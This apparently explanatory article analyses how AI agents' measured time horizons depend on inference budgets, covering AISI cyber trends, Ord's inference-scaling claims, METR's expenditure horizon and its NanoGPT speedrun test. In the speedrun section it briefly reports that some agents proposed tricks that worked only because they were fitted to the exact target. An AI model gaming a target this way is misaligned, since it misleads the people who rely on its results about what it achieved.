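| Old model | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| New model | 2 hours | 8 hours |

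The horizon grows from 1 hour to 8, which is three doublings. Switching to the new model first, at the small budget, adds one doubling, and raising the budget then adds two. Raising the budget first adds one doubling, and switching to the new model then adds two. The new model therefore accounts for a third of the doublings in the first case and two thirds in the second.

The new model alone would double the time horizon, and so would the larger budget alone. The third doubling appears only when the evaluators change both. An analyst could average the results of changing the model first and changing the budget first, which would credit each with one and a half doublings, but the average would not show that the third doubling requires both changes.

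The order wouldn't matter if a larger budget multiplied both models' horizons by the same factor. If each model's horizon follows a power law in the budget, with exponents a₁ and a₂, the part that needs both changes is

(a₂ − a₁) × log₂(B₂/B₁)

If the large budget in the example is eight times the small one, the exponents are 1/3 for the old model and 2/3 for the new one. Multiplying the difference of 1/3 by the three doublings of the budget gives the one doubling that requires both the new model and the large budget.

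The split also depends on whether the budget is fixed in dollars or as a fraction of human pay. Suppose the small budget is $5, the large one is $40 and a human costs $120 an hour. The old model then does one-hour tasks for about 4% of the human's pay, and the new model does eight-hour tasks for the same percentage. The better model therefore accounts for all three doublings at a fixed fraction of human pay, but only one or two at a fixed dollar budget. Greenblatt prefers to fix the fraction, and Redwood's trend does so by capping spending at 1/32 of human pay.

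Under METR's plateau rule, a larger budget would have added little to an old model's horizon. If we measure the effect of raising the budget first and then the effect of switching to the new model, we therefore attribute nearly all the growth to the new model. Measuring the effects in the other order requires the new model's horizon at the old model's budget, which METR's chart doesn't show. METR's curves of horizon against spending are only a rough substitute, because they come from runs with a large budget.

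### Growth in cyber horizons at fixed budgets

In its July 2026 analysis, AISI fitted a separate trend to the 80% cyber horizons at each token budget. For models released over the past year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

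Within each trend, every model has the same cap on tokens per task, so neither rate includes any growth in the budget. The growth comes from the models, including any improvement in how efficiently they use tokens. Even at the low cap, horizons grew at least sixteenfold over the year.

Together with AISI's frontier horizons of 2 and 14 hours, these rates allow a rough split of the year's growth. The middle of the range for the small budget is 79 days, or 4.6 doublings a year. A trend 60% steeper gives 7.4 doublings. Working backwards from the current frontier gives these horizons:

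| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A year earlier | About 5 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| July 2026 | 2 hours | 14 hours |

An evaluator who used 2.5 million tokens in July 2025 and 50 million in July 2026 would have measured time horizons of 5 minutes and 14 hours, an increase of 7.4 doublings. Switching to the newer models at 2.5 million tokens accounts for 4.6 of those doublings, or 62%, and then raising the budget accounts for the other 2.8. If the budget is raised first, the older models gain nothing from it, so switching models accounts for all 7.4 doublings.

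The second result is too extreme. AISI's two trend lines meet about a year before the analysis, which would mean the frontier models of that time gained nothing from twenty times as many tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on capture-the-flag tasks, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens. If the larger budget had doubled the old models' horizon to 10 minutes, the new models' share in this order would be 86%.

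The 5-minute starting point is also uncertain. The line for the small budget, extended to Claude Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, gives a horizon of about 9 minutes, but AISI had estimated 16 minutes for that model at that budget. A longer starting horizon would reduce the total growth but change the shares only slightly. The uncertainty in the 14-hour estimate matters more. If the true figure were 8 hours, the budget would account for two doublings instead of 2.8, and the model's share at the small budget would rise to about 70%.

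### AISI's earlier figure of 4.7 months

In February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months, or about 143 days. That estimate also used a cap of 2.5 million tokens, but it covered a longer period, starting with the first reasoning models in late 2024. It didn't include Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

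The effect of the larger budget is the 60% difference between trends for the same period. Comparing doubling times of 4.7 months and 40 to 50 days overstates this effect, because most of the roughly threefold difference in growth has other causes. With the cap still at 2.5 million tokens, the doubling time fell from 143 days to between 67 and 91 when AISI looked only at the past year's models. AISI also changed the statistical fit, which may account for some of the fall.

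AISI chose a fixed cap to make results comparable over time, and the cap keeps rising budgets from contributing to the trend. However, it also limits how fast the measured horizon can grow, because longer tasks need more tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, no model would have completed AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, although the newest models can now complete it with larger budgets.

In AISI's results, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, though the averages don't show this. A rising horizon at a fixed budget therefore doesn't mean the new model is a better choice for every task.

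### Which abilities improved between generations?

A time horizon can lengthen because a newer model solves tasks that no earlier model could, solves familiar tasks more consistently, or needs fewer tokens and so finishes within the cap. McFadyen and colleagues measured these three effects separately. They compared three successive releases from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on the five non-cyber benchmarks, and added AISI's earlier capture-the-flag runs.

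The paper counts a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two independent runs, so a single lucky success is not enough. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve those tasks. For each benchmark, the paper estimates how the three measures changed with model generation, adjusting for task difficulty.

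| Benchmark | Tasks within reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | More | Higher | Fewer |
| TerminalBench | More | Higher | Fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | More | Higher | Fewer |
| FrontierMath | More | Higher | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | More | Higher | No clear change |
| HealthBench | More | No clear change | Fewer |

Reach grew on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, the gains in reach were mostly on the harder problems. Reach grew most on FrontierMath, though that result comes from only 12 problems, and least on SWE-Bench Pro.

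McFadyen and colleagues repeated the efficiency analysis using only tasks that every model could solve, because newer models may also solve harder tasks, which need more tokens and could hide efficiency gains on the old ones. On the four benchmarks where efficiency had improved, it changed in much the same way as in the original analysis, so the mix of tasks doesn't explain why the gains were uneven.

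Output tokens are a limited measure of an agent's efficiency because most of its budget goes on input. The agent in the first section's example writes 40,000 tokens over a hundred steps and reads 5.05 million. If a newer model wrote the same 40,000 tokens in fifty steps, and the tools still returned 600 tokens per step, it would read only about 1.8 million. Its efficiency would be unchanged by McFadyen and colleagues' measure, but it could do much more work before reaching a cap that counts input.

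Gains in reach and reliability help explain why AISI's trend is steeper at the larger budget. If a new model differed from the old one only in needing half as many tokens, its horizon at any budget would equal the old model's horizon at twice that budget. Because the old model's curve flattens as the budget grows, the improvement would be greatest at small budgets and almost vanish at large ones. AISI found the opposite, so its newer models must have improved in more than efficiency. They solve long tasks that the older ones failed however many tokens they used.

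AISI's simulated attack is an extreme example. Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before 100 million tokens, at what McFadyen and colleagues take to be the limit of its ability, so a larger budget would add little. Later models completed many more steps with the same budget, so most of the improvement comes from better models, whether the change in model or the change in budget is counted first. The newest model, Mythos Preview, also levelled off, but only after completing most of the attack.

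Reliability has a particularly strong effect on 80% horizons. If a model goes from solving a task in two of five runs to solving it in all five, its success rate rises from 40% to 100%, even though it hasn't solved a new task. This improvement doesn't require a larger budget, and it may lower the cost per success because fewer runs fail. For someone who pays for agents, this is more useful than a new success that needs 50 million tokens.

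### Does reasoning help mainly because the answers are longer?

Reinforcement learning teaches reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, which changes the model and also makes each use cost more. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the two effects for one reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. He compared it with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed Anthropic had built it from.

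Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's benchmark scores against the number of output tokens and drew a line through them. He used the line to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would have scored with as many tokens as the older model used. The difference between this estimate and the older model's score is the gain at equal tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from Sonnet 3.7 using more tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
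|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens and so cost up to 30 times as much. Ord concluded that most of the benefit of this training came from longer reasoning, which users pay for every time, rather than from better performance at the same cost.

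Ord's calculation first switches to the new model at the old budget, then raises the budget. This attributes less of the gain to the model than the reverse order would whenever new models make better use of tokens. The reverse order requires the older model's score with 30 times as many tokens, which Ord didn't have. If the extra tokens would not have improved that score, the reverse order attributes all 34 points gained on MATH level 5 to the new training. If they would have added 10 points, it attributes 24 points, or 71%, to the training, compared with 18% in Ord's order.

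Ord recognises that the training taught the model to use long reasoning productively, but he credits the tokens because he wants to know which gains bring a recurring cost. His order suits that purpose, since a user who refuses to pay for longer answers would get only the 6 points. Without the training, more tokens alone would not necessarily have given the older model the same gains.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested that about half of the gain came from training and half from using more tokens. They used Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched off as the intermediate point in their comparison. Ord objects that even in this mode, the model wrote about twice as many tokens as the older one, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from longer answers. The main advantage of his method over theirs is that it corrects for this difference.

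The exact percentages depend heavily on the line Ord drew. Scores on Mock AIME can't rise in a straight line from near 0% to 100%, and he acknowledges that an S-shaped curve would fit better. The gain at equal tokens remains the smaller part with every S-shaped curve he tried. His conclusion would be stronger if Sonnet 3.7 started from a better model than he assumed, because some of the gain at equal tokens would then have come from that model and not from the reasoning training.

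A bigger weakness is that all three results come from the same pair of models, on questions they answer in one reply. Sonnet 3.7 may also have been unusually wordy. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially shorter in the next version, Sonnet 4. The share of the gain due to more tokens could be quite different between two generations of reasoning models, since both already write long answers. Ord calls this the more important comparison, but outsiders can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because public models also change in other ways between releases. McFadyen and colleagues' results cover successive reasoning models at equal budgets. They show clear gains on most benchmarks, but not which part of the training produced them.

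### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's account. It thinks reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs of reasoning, commands or text. Harder tasks often require more steps, and this training doesn't seem to fit more steps into the computation behind each token, so a model that can do a longer task will usually need a larger budget for it. Neither the training nor the budget would be enough alone, as with the doubling in the invented example that needed both.

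A commenter on a forum copy of Ord's article, *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning are mostly gains from longer reasoning, but objects to Ord's opening claim that progress from pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, has stalled. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, but the commenter thinks it used closer to 10 than 100 times as much training compute as GPT-4. GPT-4 used about 100 times as much as GPT-3. On this view, pre-training could still bring large gains at a fixed inference budget once developers have enough hardware, while the rapid growth of reinforcement learning between 2025 and 2027 is a one-time boost.

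Forbidding written reasoning directly tests whether the models themselves have improved. The model must answer immediately, using a fixed amount of computation per token, so any improvement can't come from a longer chain of reasoning. Epoch AI reports that models' ability to solve problems this way appears to be growing exponentially, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause. Tasks that once required long reasoning might therefore come to need far fewer tokens.

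This is evidence against the idea that recent progress consists only of longer reasoning. But Epoch AI warns that better immediate answers may require larger models, which use more computing per token. The test also doesn't measure how much of an agent's time horizon comes from this ability, since an agent on a long task has to run commands and respond to what happens.

### How much inference replaces a larger training run?

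Spending on training and spending on inference can partly replace each other. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in MIRI's technical governance programme, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute would need about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference compute to get the same result.

In his example, from GPQA Diamond, models in the lower band of training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while those in a band ten times higher needed 111,300. Those figures differ by a factor of 14, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4. Both values fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude.

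The exchange rate helps to show when developers should prefer a better model to longer runs. Let a large training run cost 1 unit of computing, and let the finished model use F units for inference over its lifetime. A training run a tenth of the size saves 0.9 units but multiplies inference by r. The larger run uses less computing in total if

1 + F < 0.1 + rF, so F > 0.9 / (r − 1)

The larger training run saves compute overall once lifetime inference exceeds about 4% of its training compute if r is 25, or about 7% if r is 14. Ord wrote in 2025 that major AI companies were already starting to spend more on serving their models than on training them, so F may be above 1. Replacing training with longer inference runs would then be very wasteful for a widely used model, though it could still make sense for a capability that customers rarely need.

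This exchange is impossible if a small model's performance levels off below the desired score, however much inference it uses. The rate of exchange also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more, possibly because the tasks were easy enough for it to do well.

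The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder benchmarks. If the same holds for long agent tasks, an exchange rate based on GPQA Diamond would overstate how well extra inference can substitute for training on them. Training and inference would also increase each other's value most on the tasks that determine the best models' time horizons.

Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent change across release periods in how much scores rise per additional token, whereas AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute. Both findings can be true if newer models gain at a similar rate but continue gaining for longer, as the later plateaus in his data suggest. A comparison between 2.5 and 50 million tokens would then show larger gains for newer models. The difference in tasks may also matter, because his data come mostly from question benchmarks.

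### Equal tokens are not equal computing

A newer model can use more computation than an older one even when both process the same number of tokens. The computation per token depends mainly on a model's active parameters, the ones it uses to process that token. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, while the smaller has 3.6 billion active parameters. The larger model therefore does about 42% more computation per token.

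An evaluator would have to give the smaller model about 14.2 million tokens to match the computation the larger model uses for 10 million. At AISI's exponent of 0.65 for cyber tasks, the extra tokens would lengthen the smaller model's time horizon by about 26%. In a comparison at equal token counts, that 26% would count as evidence of a better model. Outsiders can't make this correction for most leading commercial models because developers don't publish the number of active parameters.

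The same problem affects the exchange rate between training and inference, because Ruiloba Portilla measures inference in tokens. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller. If it does a third as much computing per token, 14 times as many tokens require just under five times as much computing. In that case, lifetime inference would have to exceed about a quarter of the training compute, rather than 7%, for the larger training run to reduce total compute.

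Newer models don't necessarily use more compute per token. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers increasingly train smaller models on more data than the standard recipe recommends for a given amount of training compute. Relative to that recipe, model size has fallen by about 42% a year. These models cost more to train than their size suggests but are cheaper to run. Comparing models at equal tokens could therefore understate progress when the newer model is smaller than its predecessor.

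Researchers can also match budgets by price, but prices include the provider's profit and change with competition. Choosing price over tokens can greatly affect the result. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2's efficiency gain over o4-mini looks almost three times as large by tokens as by price.

### When inference and training pay for better models

Developers can also use inference to train a better model. They can let a model reason at great length, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model on them. The next model may solve similar problems with far fewer tokens. In a test at a fixed budget, the whole gain would appear to come from the new model, even though the developer spent heavily on inference to create it. Ruiloba Portilla argues that falling inference costs make this method more attractive, but his data can't show how much developers rely on it.

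More training compute also produces better models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that exponential growth in compute drove the growth of time horizons from 2019 to 2025. If so, even the gain at a fixed token budget depends on what the developer spends before release, though not on the cost of each task.

The source of the growth matters for whether the trend can continue. The paper's model ties horizon growth to compute growth, though the paper describes its experimental evidence as limited. In one case based on OpenAI's projection of its future compute, agents reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than they would if the past trend continued. Holding the inference budget fixed would not prevent this delay, because the slowdown would come from model training.

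## How can horizons be reported so that spending is visible?

Evaluators can make spending visible by publishing the curve of performance against spending, instead of one horizon at one budget. The curve shows what a cheap run achieves, what an expensive one adds and whether performance was still rising when the test ended. People still need single numbers for charts and headlines, but every method of reducing the curve to one number loses information. METR has reviewed these methods and added its own, the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which an agent achieves at least as much as a human would for the same money.

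In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued for such curves. He thinks single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety, because longer reasoning, scaffolds and groups of agents all raise performance by using more inference. He also wants developers to allow for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond. A test that spends $10 per attempt could miss an ability that appears only at $1,000, which a determined attacker might well pay.

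Curves can mislead too, because most plot spending on a logarithmic axis. Exponentially rising costs then look like steady progress, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out. If each tenfold increase in spending adds ten percentage points, going from 20% to 80% takes a million times the spending.

### From a curve to a single number

METR's review of metrics starts from two functions of spending x, the agent's score s_A(x) and a human's score s_H(x). The score can be the share of tasks solved, the probability of solving one task, or the quality of a solution. Spending can be in dollars, tokens or hours, but a comparison with humans needs a common unit, usually dollars.

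In the invented example below, a human and two agents try to speed up a program. The human gains 1% for every $2,500.

| Spending | Human | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.04% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| $2,250 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.95% |
| $2,500 | 1% | 0.9% | 1% |
| $10,000 | 4% | 0.9% | 2% |

Which agent looks better depends on the metric:

| Metric | Agent A | Agent B | Has no value when |
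|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $1,000 | 0.8% | 0.6% | – |
| Score at $10,000 | 0.9% | 2% | – |
| Score at the plateau | 0.9% | None yet | The curve keeps rising |
| Spending needed for 1% | None | $2,500 | The agent never reaches the score |
| Expenditure horizon | $2,250 | $2,500 | The agent beats the human at every budget |
| Largest saving over a human | $1,150 | $500 | The human can't match the agent's score |

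Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed budget. This score is always defined, but it doesn't show how the agents would compare at other budgets. METR considers it sufficient when the curves of score against budget flatten early. Evaluators sometimes choose a low budget because at a higher one most models would solve nearly everything and the test couldn't distinguish them.

The score at the plateau, which METR uses for its time horizons, doesn't show how much each agent spent to reach it. Whether a plateau exists can also depend on the scoring scale. *When Agents Slow Down* found that solutions kept improving from 100,000 tokens to 100 million, but it rated them by Elo. Drawing ten times as many independent samples always adds 400 points in Elo, because the larger set contains the best solution ten times as often as the smaller one, however slight the difference in quality. An Elo curve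 can therefore keep rising after an ordinary score has flattened.

Plots of success rates can understate improvement when the rate is already high. A rise from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points but eliminates nine tenths of the failures. METR suggests plotting −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so that each tenfold reduction in failures raises the curve by the same amount. This matters most for horizons at 80% success or higher, where a curve of raw success rates may look flat despite valuable gains.

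The spending needed to reach a fixed score is the natural measure of falling prices, but it doesn't capture anything an agent can do beyond that score. AISI's results suggest that new models, besides doing the same work for less money, solve tasks that older models couldn't solve at any tested budget, so this measure isn't enough on its own.

METR's time horizon already compares agents with humans, but it doesn't require the two to spend the same amount. It also discards information, because an agent that narrowly misses the pass mark counts the same as one that achieves nothing.

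A continuous version would keep the agent's actual score and look up what a human would have spent to match it. For instance, Agent A reaches 0.8% at $1,000, and a human would have spent $2,000 to get the same score. The evaluator learns more from each run, but needs the whole curve of human score against spending instead of one timing per task.

Another option is to divide what a human would spend to reach a given score by what the agent spends, which is the inverse of the cost ratio. Agent A reaches a score of 0.5% for $100 and the human reaches it for $1,250, so the result is 12.5. According to METR, this is the human comparison that remains useful once agents outperform people at every budget.

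### The expenditure horizon

METR defines the expenditure horizon as

sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

or, in words, the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats the human. On a chart, it is the spending at which the agent's flattening curve crosses the human's steadier one. METR proposed it in July 2026 for optimisation problems, where progress has a continuous score. The human's costs include labour, and the agent's include tokens and the computing for experiments. Counting experiments is important in AI research, where they can cost more than the people or agents who design them.

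The measure works only if returns to spending fall faster for agents than for humans. METR thinks this is true of current agents, which tend to beat humans at small budgets and lose to them at large ones. If agents eventually beat humans at every budget, the agent and human curves will no longer cross and the horizon will have no finite value. The horizon is also unstable when the curves are nearly parallel, because a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way.

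In METR's "apple-picking" model, a company whose agent beats a human for $1,000 can't double its gain by running the agent again, because agents can find only some of the possible improvements. The first run makes most of these, while a human can still find others. An agent's expenditure horizon should therefore be shorter on a program that other agents have already optimised. In this model, earlier human work doesn't shorten it in the same way.

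The expenditure horizon is not a recommended budget, because using the agent up to that point saves nothing. At $2,250, Agent A and the human have achieved the same 0.9% for the same money. The best time to switch to the human is when another dollar would bring the same improvement from either. Of the example's budgets, $100 is closest to that point for Agent A, which by then has done work that would have cost $1,250 from a human. Agent B has the longer horizon but saves less than half as much. METR considers this saving a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, but finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate.

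### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants train a small language model to a target accuracy on eight H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, entrants set 82 records and reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two contributors who held 25 of the records. They recalled spending 142 hours on six of those records, which together gave a 9.8% speedup, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from its code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records in the interviews, so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, a 1% speedup costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

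For the agents' curves, METR gave each of six models one run of up to five days and $10,000, with 32 processors for experiments. The agents started from record 78, which trains the model in 85.56 seconds, so a 1% speedup saves less than a second. Training times vary by chance, and an agent that keeps its best result will tend to keep a lucky one. METR therefore reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving both with an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300.

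Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. Opus 4.8's most valuable change was to devote a larger share of training to the last stage, so that training reached the target about 60 steps sooner. GPT-5.5 rewrote the code that loads the training data, which the speedrun's maintainer particularly liked, but it also tried about 650 variants that mostly adjusted the same few settings. Both models proposed tricks that worked only because they were fitted to the exact target.

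The maintainer would accept changes that account for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Opus 4.8's acceptable changes therefore give a speedup of about 0.9%, which would cost $2,250 in human labour at METR's rate. The agent could spend up to $10,000 on its run.

Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents used their processors wastefully. But cheaper experiments would not have helped much. Even if Opus 4.8 had reached its 1.5% instantly and for free, a human would have caught up after spending $3,750, not far above the measured $3,300. The agent was limited by how few improvements it could find. METR puts the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000, so a horizon of a few thousand dollars implies only a small contribution from agents working alone.

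### How much depends on the human estimate?

METR recalculated the horizons of the two best models using a lower and a higher human cost. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost of a 1% speedup gives the speedup at which the curves cross.

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Speedup there | GPT-5.5: horizon | Speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
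| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

METR argues that the method tolerates errors in the human estimate, because the ranking of models and the speedup at the crossing should change little. The table supports this between $2,500 and $10,000. Between $1,000 and $2,500 it doesn't. There the speedup changes elevenfold for Opus 4.8, its horizon changes more than 27-fold, and the two models swap places. (The $14,400 is more than any run could spend, so it presumably assumes that the agent would have made no further progress.)

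The difference arises because, if the agent's score grows as x^e with its spending x and each 1% costs the human c dollars, the horizon is proportional to c^(1/(1−e)). Doubling c roughly doubles the horizon where the agent's curve is flat (e close to 0), and quadruples it where e is 0.5. The horizon is therefore most sensitive to the estimate of human cost when the agent is still making good progress, which is when the result is most interesting.

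The true human cost could easily differ from $2,500. METR's 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which alone puts the cost of 1% between about $1,600 and $3,900. The interviews and the model's estimates agree partly because METR used the interviews to correct the model. One contributor remembered spending 40 hours on a record that the model had estimated at about 7 hours.

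METR understates the cost of human work by leaving out several things. One contributor spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about the speedrun and discussing it with others, which his estimates for individual records don't include. Spread over his 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average of 24 hours in the interviews. METR also leaves out most of the effort of people whose ideas never produced a record and of researchers whose papers inspired some that did. The contributors' own spending on processors is a smaller omission, at $3,000–4,000 each, or less than a tenth of the value of their labour.

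The agents' results are also uncertain, because each model had only one run. METR's error bands cover noise in the timing of solutions, but not the chance that a second run would have produced different ideas.

NanoGPT may also be a poor guide to other research. A training run takes under two minutes, so agents can test ideas cheaply, whereas testing an idea for a frontier model may take millions of dollars of computing. Record 78 already included some improvements by agents, which shortens the measured horizons. Starting from an older record would avoid this, but when METR tried one from 2024, the models seemed to have learned later solutions from their training data, so METR discarded those runs. Developers may also have trained their models on the speedrun itself.

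The Decoder notes that METR tested none of the models released after Opus 4.8, such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends. The study also covers only agents working alone. A researcher working with an agent might do better than either would alone, though METR's earlier work found that people can do worse with AI help than without it.

### AISI's proposals

AISI has begun to test frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. At each budget it reports reach (which tasks a model can solve) and reliability (how often it solves them). If reach is still rising at the largest budget, a low score is more likely to result from too few tokens than from a lack of ability.

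McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets across a wide range. Comparing them at a single matched budget is fair to both models but may still mislead, since AISI's cyber trend is steeper at larger budgets. They also want evaluators to publish and justify the rest of the protocol, including how often an agent may submit an answer, what feedback it receives and whether it uses its tokens in one run or several. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound, and evaluators should describe it as one.

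AISI is also working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising as the budget grows. An evaluator could then set a high enough cap without overspending. However, reliability can keep improving after reach has levelled off. A budget large enough to show which tasks a model can solve may still be too small to measure its 80% horizon, which depends on solving them consistently.

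A curve can also look flat before it rises. No model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who counted only completed attacks would have seen zeros at 5, 10 and 20 million and might have stopped there. Counting how many of the 32 steps each agent completed would have shown the progress. Evaluators will probably need to give this kind of partial credit when they set minimum informative budgets for long tasks.

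Finally, AISI is developing ways to forecast results at high budgets from low-budget runs. If the horizon follows a power law in the budget, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes a forecast at twenty times the budget by only about 35%. The greater risk is that the curve flattens just beyond the low-budget runs, as it did for some older models. Forecasts would therefore need to be checked against a few high-budget runs, and would be least reliable for a new model that uses large budgets differently from its predecessors.

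### Which budget rule suits which question?

| Budget rule | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token cap | What can the model do with this allowance? | The longest tasks run out of tokens first |
| Cap proportional to human cost | What can the model do for this fraction of human pay? | Errors in human times and wages change the budget |
| Spending until the plateau | What can the model do when money hardly matters? | Costs differ between models, and there may be no plateau |

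A fixed cap is the easiest rule to apply and repeat. It suits a user with a set allowance, or an evaluator who wants to know what newer models can do with the same number of tokens.

A proportional cap rises with the length of the task. Greenblatt expects inference compute to grow roughly in line with the time horizon, even for tasks such as mathematics problems where the final answer may be a single number. If he is right, a proportional cap treats short and long tasks more evenly than a fixed one. It also suits an employer choosing between an agent and a person, if the cap is high enough to cover failed attempts and checking.

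The horizon can be very sensitive to the allowance, though. If an agent may use q tokens for each hour of human work, its horizon is the task length t for which a budget of q × t tokens gives a horizon of t. AISI's frontier horizon of 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens corresponds to an allowance of 1.25 million tokens per human hour, and its horizon of 14 hours at 50 million tokens corresponds to about 3.6 million. Less than tripling the allowance would therefore make the horizon seven times as long.

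If the horizon under a fixed budget B is kB^a, where k measures how good the model is, the horizon under a proportional cap is

t = (k × q^a)^(1/(1−a))

With AISI's exponent of a = 0.65, a new model that doubles the horizon at every fixed budget would lengthen it about sevenfold under a proportional cap, because longer tasks get bigger budgets. The same models can therefore show faster growth under a proportional cap, as in Redwood's trend, than under a fixed cap. If a were 1 or more, the extra budget for a longer task would always be enough to complete it, and the proportional cap would give no finite horizon. Near a plateau, a is close to 0 and the two caps give the same result.

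Spending until performance plateaus suits questions about danger, where evaluators want to know what a well-funded user could do. It doesn't give a definite horizon for AISI's cyber tasks, because all ten models were still improving at the cap. It also becomes more expensive over time, as MIRI finds that the largest useful budget grows with newer models.

An evaluator can use more than one rule, because a single set of runs with a high cap can be used to estimate all three horizons, though less precisely than separate tests. The extra estimates cost almost nothing, so an evaluator who has paid for high-budget runs has little reason to publish only one horizon.

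### Who can afford high-budget tests?

METR's suite has 228 tasks, and six attempts at each make 1,368 runs per model. Testing a model would cost about $14,000 at $10 a run, AISI's average on cyber tasks, and about $340,000 at $250 a run, roughly what Opus 4.7 needed to rebuild gotree. If every run could cost as much as those on NanoGPT, the total could reach $13.7 million. METR already warns that its limited capacity may delay measurements or lead it to skip some models, so higher budgets on every task could leave more models untested.

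Most short tasks never need such budgets. If spending is capped at 1/32 of human pay, at the wage Kwa and colleagues used, one attempt at a 40-hour task could cost up to $180, and six attempts about $1,080. Paying one person to do the task would cost $5,744. For tasks of this length, timing people may therefore be a bigger obstacle than running agents, although evaluators can reuse the human times for every model. If the cap were full human pay, six attempts could cost about $34,500 per task for each model.

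METR expects continuous scores to reveal differences between models in fewer runs than pass-or-fail scores. Evaluators could also save the state of each run that reaches its limit and continue the run later with more tokens. This would be cheaper than starting again, and it would extend the curve without giving the agent the advantage of a second attempt.
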